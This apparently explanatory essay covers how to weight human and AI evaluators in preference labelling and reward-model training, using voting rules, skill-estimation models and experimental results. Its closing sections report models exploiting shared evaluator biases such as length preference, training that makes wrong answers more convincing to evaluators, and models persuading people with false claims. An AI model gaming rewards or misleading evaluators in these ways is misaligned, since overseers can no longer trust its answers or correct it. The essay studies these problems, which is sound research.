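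Twenty random items are too few to show that Ines is better than Ruth, which would take about 300. A laboratory can avoid most of that work by checking what the missed items have in common. Once it notices that the wrong answer was always the longer one, it can add ten gold items of that kind. Ruth and Omar would get all ten wrong, while Ines would get about eight right if she misses a fifth of them. The laboratory would then know to distrust Ruth and Omar when they prefer the longer answer, and could send those pairs to an expert when Ines disagrees.

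Checks of this kind made a large difference in an experiment by He and colleagues. The one-parameter model was right 51.7% of the time with all 199 workers included, and 81.5% of the time after the researchers removed 70 of them. The researchers had released the abstracts in batches of 50 and labelled ten in each batch themselves. They decided whose work to inspect using these labels, each worker's agreement with the majority, and each worker's use of the rare category "other".

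The weak workers often made the same mistakes. Before the removals, only 11% of the pieces that the majority had labelled as a statement of purpose were labelled correctly. The model had probably treated some of these mistakes as correct answers and lowered its skill estimates for the workers who disagreed.

Adding one accurate labeler helped about as much as removing the weak ones. GPT-4 alone was right 83.6% of the time. When He and colleagues added its labels to those of all 199 workers, the one-parameter model's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 87.3%. Also removing the weak workers raised it only to 87.5%. Majority voting with GPT-4 and the remaining workers reached only 58.3%, because GPT-4 had just one vote. A language model that shared the workers' misconception would have made the problem worse.

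Gold items often make much less difference. Zheng and colleagues simulated a 20-item entry test on four datasets and used real test results on the fifth. When they used the scores as starting estimates for Dawid-Skene, accuracy changed by no more than about 1.2 percentage points, partly because later rounds can overwrite those estimates. On a dataset of tweets with 20 answers each, holding half the tweets' labels at the right answers didn't significantly improve accuracy on the rest. But majority voting was already right on 93% of those tweets, so there were few shared errors for gold items to correct.

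## How much more weight should a better evaluator get?

After a laboratory estimates its evaluators' accuracy, from gold items or from their agreement with one another, it has to decide how much each answer counts. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time should count for more than five evaluators combined who are each right 60% of the time. This holds only if the laboratory knows those accuracies and the evaluators make their mistakes independently, and it can rarely be sure of either.

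### The best weights for known accuracies

Suppose an evaluator with 90% accuracy prefers response A to response B. She does this 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better, so her answer makes the odds 9 to 1 in favor of A. The answer of someone with 60% accuracy makes the odds only 1.5 to 1. If the evaluators make mistakes independently, the laboratory can multiply these odds. Five people with 60% accuracy who all prefer B produce odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is not enough to overrule the 90% evaluator. Six produce odds of 11.4 to 1, which just overrules her and gives B a 56% chance of being better.

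Adding logarithms gives the same result as multiplying odds, so the calculation becomes a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

weight = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the person's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. The laboratory adds up the weights of the people who chose each response and picks the response with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman published the same weights in 1984.

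| Accuracy | Weight | Equivalent number of 60% evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 |

Equal votes can waste a very good evaluator. Suppose one person with 90% accuracy works with four who have 60%. The majority is right if she is right and at least two of the others are too, or if she is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

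0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786

So the panel is right 78.6% of the time, which is worse than the best member alone. With the weights above, the other four have a combined weight of 1.62 against her 2.20, so she decides every item and the panel is right 90% of the time. With two more 60% evaluators, the others could overrule her, but only if all six disagreed with her. This happens so rarely that the panel's accuracy rises only to 90.1%.

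Without her, a majority vote would need about 41 evaluators with 60% accuracy to reach 90% accuracy. That is far more than six because their votes mostly cancel out. A typical split is 25 to 16, a lead of only nine votes. An evaluator's weight on a single item is therefore a poor guide to how much the laboratory should pay her.

Weaker evaluators are more useful when there are several strong ones. With two 90% evaluators and three 60% ones, the strong pair decides whenever they agree, and the others break the tie when they don't. This panel is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% under equal votes. The exact weights often don't matter. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* discusses a panel of five in which two voters each have a weight of 1/3 and the other three each have 1/9.<br>

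If the two strong voters are right 90% of the time and the three weak ones 60%, these simple weights give the same decision as the logarithmic ones on every item, even though a strong voter counts 3 times as much as a weak one instead of 5.4 times. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) also warns that the mathematically optimal weights can cause problems in practice.

The rule assumes that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes and that the votes are independent. A laboratory can ensure the first condition for preference comparisons by showing the two responses in random order. For red-team verdicts, where failures are rare, it can add a starting weight in favor of "harmless". Berend and Kontorovich (2013) discuss both assumptions in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* and consider independence the truly restrictive one.

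### When does a panel beat its best member?

When a panel of three votes equally, the majority is more accurate than the best member if and only if the other two would have a larger combined weight than she would. To improve on someone with 90% accuracy, two equally accurate colleagues must each be right more than 75% of the time. To improve on someone with 80%, they must each be right more than two-thirds of the time.

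Medical diagnoses show the same pattern. In a 2016 study of breast and skin cancer diagnoses, Kurvers and colleagues combined doctors' independent judgments by following either the majority or the most confident doctor. The combined judgment tended to be more accurate than the best doctor's when the doctors were about equally accurate, but it was less accurate when their accuracy differed a lot. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* therefore recommends that hospitals consider individual accuracy when grouping doctors, for example when two radiologists read the same mammogram.

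*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same result for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back. Groups generally did better than their average reader, but they beat their best reader only when the members were similarly accurate. A hospital that knows nothing about its readers' accuracy should combine their judgments, because it can't tell which reader is best.

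Pooling can also make up for a lack of expertise. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, a single nonexpert was right 58.6% of the time, four together 64.9% and eight together 68.5%, which matched a single expert's 68.4%. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of nonspecialists did better than individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. A laboratory that can't hire enough chemists could test whether several trained generalists do as well, though eight generalists may cost more than one chemist.

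Grouping evaluators of similar skill can lower a laboratory's average accuracy. Suppose it has three evaluators with 90% accuracy and three with 60%, and splits them into two panels of three that each judge half the items. If it groups them by skill, the strong panel's majority is right 97.2% of the time and the weak panel's 64.8%, an average of 81%. If it instead puts two strong evaluators and one weak one in the first panel and the rest in the second, and uses the best weights, the panels are right 91.8% and 90% of the time, an average of about 91%. Grouping by skill makes sense mainly when the laboratory can send its most important items to the strong panel.

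### What luck does to the weights

A laboratory has to estimate accuracy from a test, and logarithmic weights magnify the errors in high scores. An evaluator whose true accuracy is 75% should get a weight of 1.10, but if she scores 90% on the test, she gets 2.20. On a 20-item test, she has about a 1 in 11 chance of scoring 90% or more.

Mistakes like this can make weighted votes worse than equal ones. Suppose three evaluators are all truly 75% accurate but score 90%, 70% and 70% on a 20-item test. With equal votes, the panel would be right 84.4% of the time. With weights based on their scores, the one who scored 90% gets 2.20 and the other two get 1.69 combined, so she decides every item and the panel is right only 75% of the time.

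A perfect score is even worse, because it gives the evaluator infinite weight. Someone with 90% accuracy has a 12% chance of getting all 20 items right. If two people with perfect scores disagree, the formula gives no answer.

Berend and Kontorovich show that a longer test helps once it contains enough right answers and enough wrong answers from each person. The best evaluators are therefore the hardest to weight, because they make so few mistakes. Someone with 95% accuracy makes about five mistakes on a 100-item test, and one or two more or fewer would change her weight considerably.

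The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average of the pool before calculating the weight:

estimated accuracy = pool average + reliability × (score − pool average)

The table applies this to someone who scores 90%, in a pool where true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

| Items in the test | Reliability | Estimated accuracy | Weight | Compared with an average evaluator |
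|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 78% | 1.25 | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 0.61 | 82% | 1.53 | 1.8 times |
| 200 | 0.86 | 87% | 1.92 | 2.3 times |
| Unlimited | 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 2.6 times |

Shrinking restores the three-person panel's accuracy to 84.4%. The lucky evaluator's weight falls to 1.25, less than her colleagues' combined 1.69, so any two members can outvote the third.

In this pool, shrinking is equivalent to adding about 32 imaginary items to everyone's test and assuming each person got 70% of them right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses a milder version that adds one right and one wrong answer, so the weight is ln((right + 1) ÷ (wrong + 1)). This prevents infinite weights, but someone with 18 right answers out of 20 still gets a weight of 1.85. A laboratory that knows how much its evaluators differ can do better by shrinking scores towards the group's average.

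*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) recommends a less extreme weight of 2*p* − 1 for questions with two answers. It is nearly proportional to the logarithmic weight for evaluators just above 50% accuracy, but it never exceeds 1. Someone with 99% accuracy then counts as much as 4.9 evaluators with 60% accuracy, instead of 11.3. Li and Yu argue that this is safer when the accuracy estimates are noisy. But Berend and Kontorovich point out that a rule of this kind can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

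### Are simpler rules good enough?

Even knowing each evaluator's exact accuracy may improve a panel only slightly. Suppose five evaluators have accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow the best evaluator | 80.0% |
| Equal votes for all five | 84.0% |
| Equal votes for the best three | 84.5% |
| Best possible weights for all five | 85.4% |

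The best possible weights beat equal votes by only 1.4 percentage points, and errors in the estimates would reduce that gain. Keeping the best three and counting them equally is slightly better than using all five and costs 40% less per item.

Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a rule of this kind, the "select crowd", in 2014. An employer ranks people by past accuracy, keeps the top few and averages their answers with equal weights. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) reports that Mannes and colleagues found three to six well-chosen people can do as well as the whole crowd. The rule needs only a rough ranking, and someone who gets into the group by luck contributes only one of the several answers being averaged.

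Budescu and Chen weighted people by their contribution, which is how much the crowd's score falls when their forecasts are left out. Suppose two forecasters give an event an 80% chance, a third gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen. On a scale where 100 is perfect, their average forecast scores 60. Without the third forecaster it would have scored 36, so her contribution is +24. Without one of the others it would have scored 70, so each of their contributions is −10. A person contributes most by being right when the rest of the crowd is wrong, as Ines is on the pairs that Ruth and Omar misjudge.

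Budescu and Chen tested this on 1,233 volunteers who forecast 104 current events on a public website. They estimated contributions for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and kept the 220 or so whose contributions were positive. To avoid testing the weights on the data that produced them, they left out one event at a time, calculated the weights from the others and scored the forecast for the missing event, on a scale where always answering 50% would have scored 75.

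| Rule | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Equal weights, all 420 people | 83.7 |
| Past-accuracy weights, best 220 people | 80.1 |
| Past-accuracy weights, all 420 people | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between equal weights and a perfect score. About 60% of this improvement came from choosing whom to keep, and 40% from weighting them differently. For 90 later events, Budescu and Chen updated the weights as results came in. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of these events, but did worse on economic questions.

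Weighting by past accuracy did worse than not weighting. This is weak evidence against accuracy weights in general, because the volunteers chose which questions to answer, so their raw scores depended partly on how easy those questions were. Contribution weights avoid this problem, and so does giving all evaluators the same gold items.

Budescu and Chen also applied their method to professional forecasts of European inflation. The six forecasters with the highest contributions, weighted equally, gave the best score, 62.6, compared with 57.9 for everyone. Using only the top one or two gave a worse score than using the whole crowd. Six may not be the best number elsewhere, since Budescu and Chen found it by trying every size on the same data. On economic growth, the forecasters showed so little skill that neither equal nor contribution weights beat giving every outcome the same probability.

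Roger Cooke's method, which risk analysts have used for volcanic eruptions and nuclear power, sets the weights in advance. Experts first answer test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers, much like gold items, and those who do better get more weight on the real questions. Budescu and Chen cite two comparisons in which the method generally did better than both equal weights and the best expert. They also cite Soll and Larrick's warning that the method tends to give a few people too much weight, which is risky when the test questions differ from the real ones.

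Researchers have disputed how much of the advantage remains on questions not used to set the weights. The real questions often concern rare disasters, so their answers may not be known for decades, and researchers have to check the weights on test questions instead. Using the same test questions to set and check the weights would reward luck, so researchers hold some back for checking. This leaves fewer for setting the weights, which puts Cooke's method at a disadvantage. A laboratory can check its weights more easily because it can keep making new gold items.

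### How many votes is a panel worth?

All these weights can fail when evaluators make the same mistakes, even if every evaluator's accuracy is measured correctly. Ruth and Omar are each right on seven of ten pairs, so each has a weight of 0.85. Ines is right on eight and has a weight of 1.39. Ruth and Omar always agree, so their combined weight of 1.69 overrides hers whenever she disagrees, and the panel is right on seven pairs. If the laboratory counted the two as one person, Ines's weight would be larger and the panel would be right on eight.

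*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which weights that assume independence almost certainly produce a wrong answer, even though the figures for each judge are again correct. It also proves that adding more judges doesn't always help, even if each one is better than chance. If the judges' answers are linked in the same way whichever answer is right, a weighted vote is still the best rule, but its weights have to allow for the links. If the links depend on the right answer, the laboratory also has to consider which judges agree with each other on each item.

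A simple formula shows how much shared mistakes cost. If *k* evaluators are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging their answers reduces random variation as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

| Correlation between errors | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
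| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of *r*, a panel is worth at most 1 ÷ *r* independent votes, however many people join it. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 2.5 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. In the main experiment, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the 94% that Kohli estimated for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

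The same models then made preference comparisons with known answers. They were worth 1.99 votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best model alone was right 95.5%.

Better weights improved little on the majority vote. Across four datasets, neither Dawid-Skene nor weights based on measured accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would achieve. Weights that accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on the preference comparisons, but did worse than equal weights on another dataset. Such weights can easily fit noise, because correlations are hard to estimate and nine judges have 36 pairwise correlations.

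Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many. This comparison probably makes people look better than they are. Kohli had no record of how each person did across items, and instead drew ten answers at random from the pool for each item. These simulated panels can't include two people like Ruth and Omar, who share a habit on every item. The majority of people also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

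### Keeping everyone or pruning the panel

Li asked whether a laboratory should drop its weakest judges or keep them all and learn how much to trust each one. In theory, a judge whose accuracy is known can't make the best possible estimate worse, and adds nothing only if that accuracy is exactly 50%, because the laboratory can reverse the answers of anyone who is usually wrong.

In practice, dropping the weaker judges gave more accurate verdicts than weighting all of them. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses with objectively correct answers, Li used half the items to set the weights of 38 AI judges and the other half to test them. Equal votes were right 70.4% of the time. Logarithmic weights were right 73.9% of the time with all 38 judges and 80.3% with only the best three. Correlated errors probably explain much of this, since dozens of weak judges who share a mistake can outvote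 a few good ones if the weights are calculated as if each judge's errors were independent.

Li nevertheless recommends keeping every judge when the goal is a trustworthy probability rather than just a verdict. After a further step that used known answers to correct the panel's confidence, the full panel's probabilities scored better than those of the best five judges on all four benchmarks.

But this result may be unreliable, because the same correction raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. The correction only rescales the share of votes for each response, so it can't distinguish a mistaken majority from a correct one. It could reach 100% if nearly all the right answers were coded the same way, because it could then learn to give that answer every time. If so, the experiment doesn't show that weak judges improve the probabilities.

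Kohli and Li both studied AI judges, and not all of their findings apply equally well to people. The formula for effective votes works for any kind of judge, but a laboratory can't assume that its evaluators have the same correlations as nine language models. It has to measure those correlations by giving every evaluator the same gold items. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, which is a long test for a person but manageable over several months of work.

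The case for pruning is stronger for people than for AI judges, even though people's errors may be less correlated. An extra AI judge costs little and can answer thousands of test items, so a laboratory can estimate its weight precisely. An extra person has to be paid for every item, and her weight is estimated from a much shorter test. If errors have a correlation of 0.2, going from three equally good evaluators to five raises the cost by two-thirds but the number of effective votes by only 30%. The gain is even smaller if the two newcomers are weaker than the first three.

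## How do evaluator weights enter the training of a model?

When a laboratory sends each preference comparison to just one person, it can't weight votes against each other. Engineers can still account for evaluators' skill when they train the reward model, so that a careful person's labels change its scores more than a careless person's.

### A sharpness for each evaluator

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into the chance that an evaluator prefers response A to response B:

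chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *d* is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that A is chosen, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*).

This formula treats all evaluators alike. A common extension multiplies the gap by a number for each person, *s*, which we can call her sharpness:

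chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × *d*))

Suppose a careful evaluator has a sharpness of 1 and a careless one 0.2. When the gap is 2, the careful evaluator picks the better response 88% of the time and the careless one 60%. An evaluator with a sharpness of 0 picks at random.

Each label pushes the gap towards the response the evaluator chose. The size of the push is her sharpness multiplied by how surprising her choice was, which is 1 minus the probability the formula gave it. The table shows the push when an evaluator picks A.

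| Current gap (A minus B) | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The difference is largest when the label contradicts the current scores. If B is ahead by 2 and the careful evaluator picks A, the scores are probably wrong. The careless evaluator would pick A 40% of the time anyway, so her choice is weak evidence against them.

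Suppose the careful evaluator prefers A and three careless ones prefer B. If training treats all four alike, the resulting gap is −1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that an evaluator prefers B. With the sharpness values above, the gap is +0.74, so we would expect a careful evaluator to prefer A 68% of the time.

Engineers rarely know an evaluator's sharpness in advance, so they estimate it together with the scores, much as the Dawid-Skene model estimates error rates together with answers. They also have to fix the scale, because doubling every score and halving every sharpness would leave the predicted labels unchanged.

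*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when evaluators differ, scores that allow for the differences are strictly more precise than scores that ignore them, provided there is enough data and the formula is right. The proof doesn't give the size of the improvement or the amount of data needed.

### Crowd-BT and evaluators who answer backwards

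An older method describes carelessness differently. Xi Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT in 2013. It assumes that each evaluator forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry formula, reports it with probability *q*, and reports the opposite the rest of the time:

chance of reporting A = *q* × (chance of preferring A) + (1 − *q*) × (chance of preferring B)

The two methods make different predictions about easy comparisons. Suppose an evaluator picks the better response 60% of the time when the gap is 2. If her problem is low sharpness, she will be right 88% of the time when the gap is 10, because she can see large differences. Under Crowd-BT, her *q* is about 0.63, and she will be right only 63% of the time however obvious the answer is. Low sharpness better describes someone who reads the responses but misses subtle faults, while Crowd-BT better describes someone who often clicks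 without reading. A laboratory can tell which kind of evaluator she is by giving her some very easy gold items.

Both methods can also learn from someone who reliably picks the worse response, as one of the contractors in Cox's report admitted doing. In Crowd-BT, that person has a *q* near 0. In the other method, their sharpness becomes negative, which reverses their labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, trained simulated robots this way, with simulated evaluators. When they replaced a random evaluator with a backwards one in one set of tests on a walking robot, the robot's score with 500 comparisons rose from 263 to 533, because reversed labels, unlike random ones, carry information about which option is better.

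We can't tell from the labels alone, or from the agreement rates between evaluators, which evaluators are backwards. If we reverse the sign of every score and every sharpness, each product *s* × *d* stays the same, so every label is as likely as before. A laboratory that got the sign wrong would train its model to give the worst answers it could.

Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the majority sets the direction. With three reliable evaluators and one backwards, this gave the correct direction in all 200 runs, while starting from large random scores gave it in only 36%. With one reliable evaluator and three backwards, starting from zero failed every time.

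A few gold items remove the need to trust the majority. Suppose the method estimates that Ines is right 90% of the time. The reversed solution, which fits the labels equally well, puts her at 10%. If she gets nine out of ten gold items right, the odds are about 43 million to 1 in favor of the first solution. If enough evaluators have judged the same pairs, this also settles which solution is right for everyone else, because the estimates can only be reversed all together. Choosing between the two solutions takes far fewer gold items than measuring any evaluator's accuracy.

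### What is a label worth?

Careless labels still contain some information, so a laboratory could buy many cheap ones instead of a few good ones. Whether this saves money depends on how many cheap labels the laboratory needs.

Suppose two responses are so close that a perfectly reliable evaluator would prefer A only 55% of the time. Under Crowd-BT's model, an evaluator who reports that preference correctly 90% of the time will choose A 54% of the time, and one who reports it correctly 60% of the time will choose A 51% of the time. The first evaluator's rate is four percentage points above chance and the second's is one. Because the random variation in each label is about the same for both, detecting a difference a quarter as large takes 4², or 16, times as many labels.

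In general, for closely matched responses:

information per label is proportional to (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is how often the evaluator reports correctly. For 90%, the square is 0.64, and for 60% it is 0.04.

The figure of 16 is larger than the 5.4 implied by the log-odds weights for panels, because those 5.4 evaluators would all have to agree. The ratio is higher on clearer comparisons, reaching about 25 when a perfectly reliable evaluator would choose the better response 88% of the time.

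The table converts this into pay, assuming that a 60% evaluator is paid $15 an hour and that everyone works at the same speed. The last column is the wage at which the laboratory gets the same information per dollar from each evaluator.

| Accuracy | Equivalent labels from 60% evaluators | Break-even hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | $15 |
| 70% | 4 | $60 |
| 80% | 9 | $135 |
| 90% | 16 | $240 |
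| 95% | 20 | $304 |

Higher accuracy can make up for much slower work. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time and takes ten times as long over each comparison still provides 1.6 times as much information per hour as one who is right 60% of the time. The advantage is smaller among evaluators who are already good, since one with 90% accuracy provides only 1.8 times as much information per comparison as one with 80%.

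The laboratory should base wages on estimated accuracy, not on the raw test score. The applicant who scored 90% on a 50-item test has an estimated accuracy of about 82%, so the break-even wage is about $154 instead of $240.

Sixteen cheap labels can, however, cover 16 different requests, and a reward model that has seen few kinds of request may learn more from that variety. The table also assumes that all mistakes are random.

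### Results with real evaluators

Gains from modelling evaluators' skill have been small on data from real people when the worst evaluators had already been removed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimated scores and evaluators' skill together from 250,249 comparisons, in which 4,091 crowd workers judged which of two photographed people was older. The plain Bradley-Terry formula ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.21% for the new method.

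Little was left to gain because the data collectors had already removed careless workers using easy gold items, which were pairs of faces with a large age gap. Each face also appeared in about 55 comparisons, enough for many random mistakes to cancel out.

The gains were larger on a smaller set, in which 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The plain formula got 68.0% right, the new method 69.6% and Crowd-BT 70.0%. The new method therefore wasn't always the best, and most of the benefit came from modelling the differences between workers rather than from the choice of method.

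*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) shows how much results depend on screening evaluators. Its method assumes that each person either judges according to the Bradley-Terry formula or answers at random, and it estimates how often each person follows the formula. This amounts to Crowd-BT without the option of answering backwards, so the method can only ignore someone who deliberately reverses their answers, whereas Crowd-BT can learn from them.

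The test used people's comparisons of pictures from 28 image-compression models. Some of these people had passed checks of their color vision, contrast sensitivity and screen quality. The test measured how often each method picked the same best model as an official competition, across 10,000 random samples of evaluators.

| Evaluators | Everyone treated alike | Crowd-BT | Aczel and colleagues' method |
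|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

The simplest method was nearly perfect with screened evaluators, while even the best method was wrong more than a third of the time with unscreened ones. A short eyesight and equipment check therefore improved accuracy more than any of the formulas did. Modelling evaluators' skill was most useful when good and bad evaluators were mixed, because it identified the good ones without a test.

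The method had less effect on the full ranking, whose correlation with the official ranking rose only from 0.837 to 0.843 with unscreened evaluators. The three researchers disclose that two of them worked for a company that sells this kind of ranking and that the company paid for the study.

### Does weighting produce a better language model?

Those experiments ranked faces, passages and image models. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, trained language models on the weighted labels. They used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them subject experts, and 11,824 comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset.

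One method first runs Dawid-Skene on the comparisons and discards likely ties. It then gives each remaining comparison more influence on training if reliable evaluators agreed about it, so a 3–2 split counts for less than a 5–0 vote.

Huang and colleagues added these steps to three methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used an automated grader to compare the models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

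| Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO | Share of hard requests on which it won |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9% |
| Equal votes | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident comparisons removed | 45.2% |
| Reliability method | 46.6% |

Dropping the comparisons that evaluators themselves felt unsure about could thus achieve about half of the gain over equal votes, without estimating anyone's skill.

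Across all the models, datasets and measures, 32 of 36 results improved and four got slightly worse. With two of the three training methods, one of them DPO, no result improved by much more than three percentage points. Results with the third, SimPO, improved by up to 20 points, but mainly where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO training had made Llama worse than it was before any training. The reliability method helped, but Llama still scored below its starting point on two of the three measures.

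The HelpSteer2 results are also hard to interpret as evidence about individual evaluators. The dataset doesn't identify its evaluators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first rating of an item as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method may have picked up something useful about the ratings, but it can't have measured any individual's skill.

MultiPref identifies its evaluators, whose estimated reliability averaged 0.65. The lowest scorers were mostly people who had judged very few items, so a laboratory that dismissed them would mainly have removed newcomers.

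### Results with simulated evaluators

The gains are much larger when researchers simulate the bad evaluators. Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers to the face data, some of whom chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen or answered backwards. As these workers' share of the crowd rose to 44%, the plain formula got much worse, while the methods that model skill held up well.

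Hosseini and colleagues used only simulated evaluators, three reliable and one that always answered backwards. A simulated robot learning to sweep an object into a hole almost never succeeded when training weighted all four equally. With signed weights, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true goal. When the fourth evaluator answered at random, the gap between the methods was smaller.

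These experiments show that the methods work when people behave as the formulas assume, but real evaluators are rarely that consistent. When Hosseini and colleagues had an evaluator give reversed labels only some of the time, the method mostly ignored those labels instead of flipping them back. A laboratory that screens its evaluators should expect gains closer to those on the face data. One that buys unscreened labels from a crowd could gain far more, but it would probably gain even more by screening.

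### Errors that training exploits

Random errors do limited damage because they leave the order of the responses intact. Suppose careful evaluators would prefer A to B 88% of the time, and the people hired have the same preferences but report the opposite 40% of the time. They will still choose A in 58% of comparisons. With enough labels, the reward model learns that A is better, but underestimates the difference.

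A habit that most evaluators share can change which answer the reward model scores higher. If most of them prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one, as Ruth and Omar do, the model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because it rewards a high score whatever the reason for it. Once the language model's answers are as accurate as it can make them, extra length may be the only way left to raise the score. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail here, because training moves the language model towards answers whose scores are too high. Many of these answers may be unlike any that evaluators saw.

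Engineers can train several reward models and average their scores. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes peculiar to one model, but all the models will overrate long answers if they learned from the same evaluators and those evaluators overrate them.

Estimating skill from agreement doesn't help either, because the methods above would rate Ruth and Omar as more skilled than Ines, as Dawid-Skene does. Aczel and colleagues' quality estimates tended to be higher for evaluators who agreed more with the final ranking (a correlation of 0.55 for screened evaluators and 0.72 for unscreened ones), but this supports the estimates only if the ranking is right.

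A laboratory can include a particular habit in the formula only if it already suspects that habit. Factor-BT, a method that Shejole and colleagues also tested, estimates how often each person decides by something irrelevant, such as a response's position on the screen, and keeps that influence out of the scores. A laboratory could do the same for length.

### Answers that mislead evaluators

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary preference training can make a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether answers the model wrote before and after training were correct. Some answers were about long reading passages, and others were computer programs.

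Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading passages and by 18% on the programs, though nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were short of time, which may limit how widely the result applies. But stronger models can write more convincing mistakes, and many paid evaluators also work quickly.

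The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments, run with several universities, in which more than 76,000 people talked to 19 models about political issues. The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive, including reward models that favored persuasive replies. The news site DIGIT reports that this kind of training systematically made the models' claims less accurate.

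Today's models are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, professional canvassers, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the models moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate test with real money, compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person for charity and a model raised about 21 pence more.

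The most worrying result for evaluation is that listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned something as often from false claims as from true ones. Persuasion depended mainly on the number of claims, accurate or not.

These listeners were giving their opinions on policy, where there is no answer key, not acting as evaluators, and nobody had asked them to check facts. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But a laboratory records a verdict as soon as the evaluator gives it, so the fading doesn't help.

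### Do better evaluators or AI help solve this?

More knowledgeable people may be a little better at resisting persuasion by models. The models were 7.0 points more persuasive than human persuaders among listeners who knew relatively little about an issue, and 5.4 points more persuasive among those who knew more. If evaluators respond similarly, hiring specialists would reduce the problem but not remove it.

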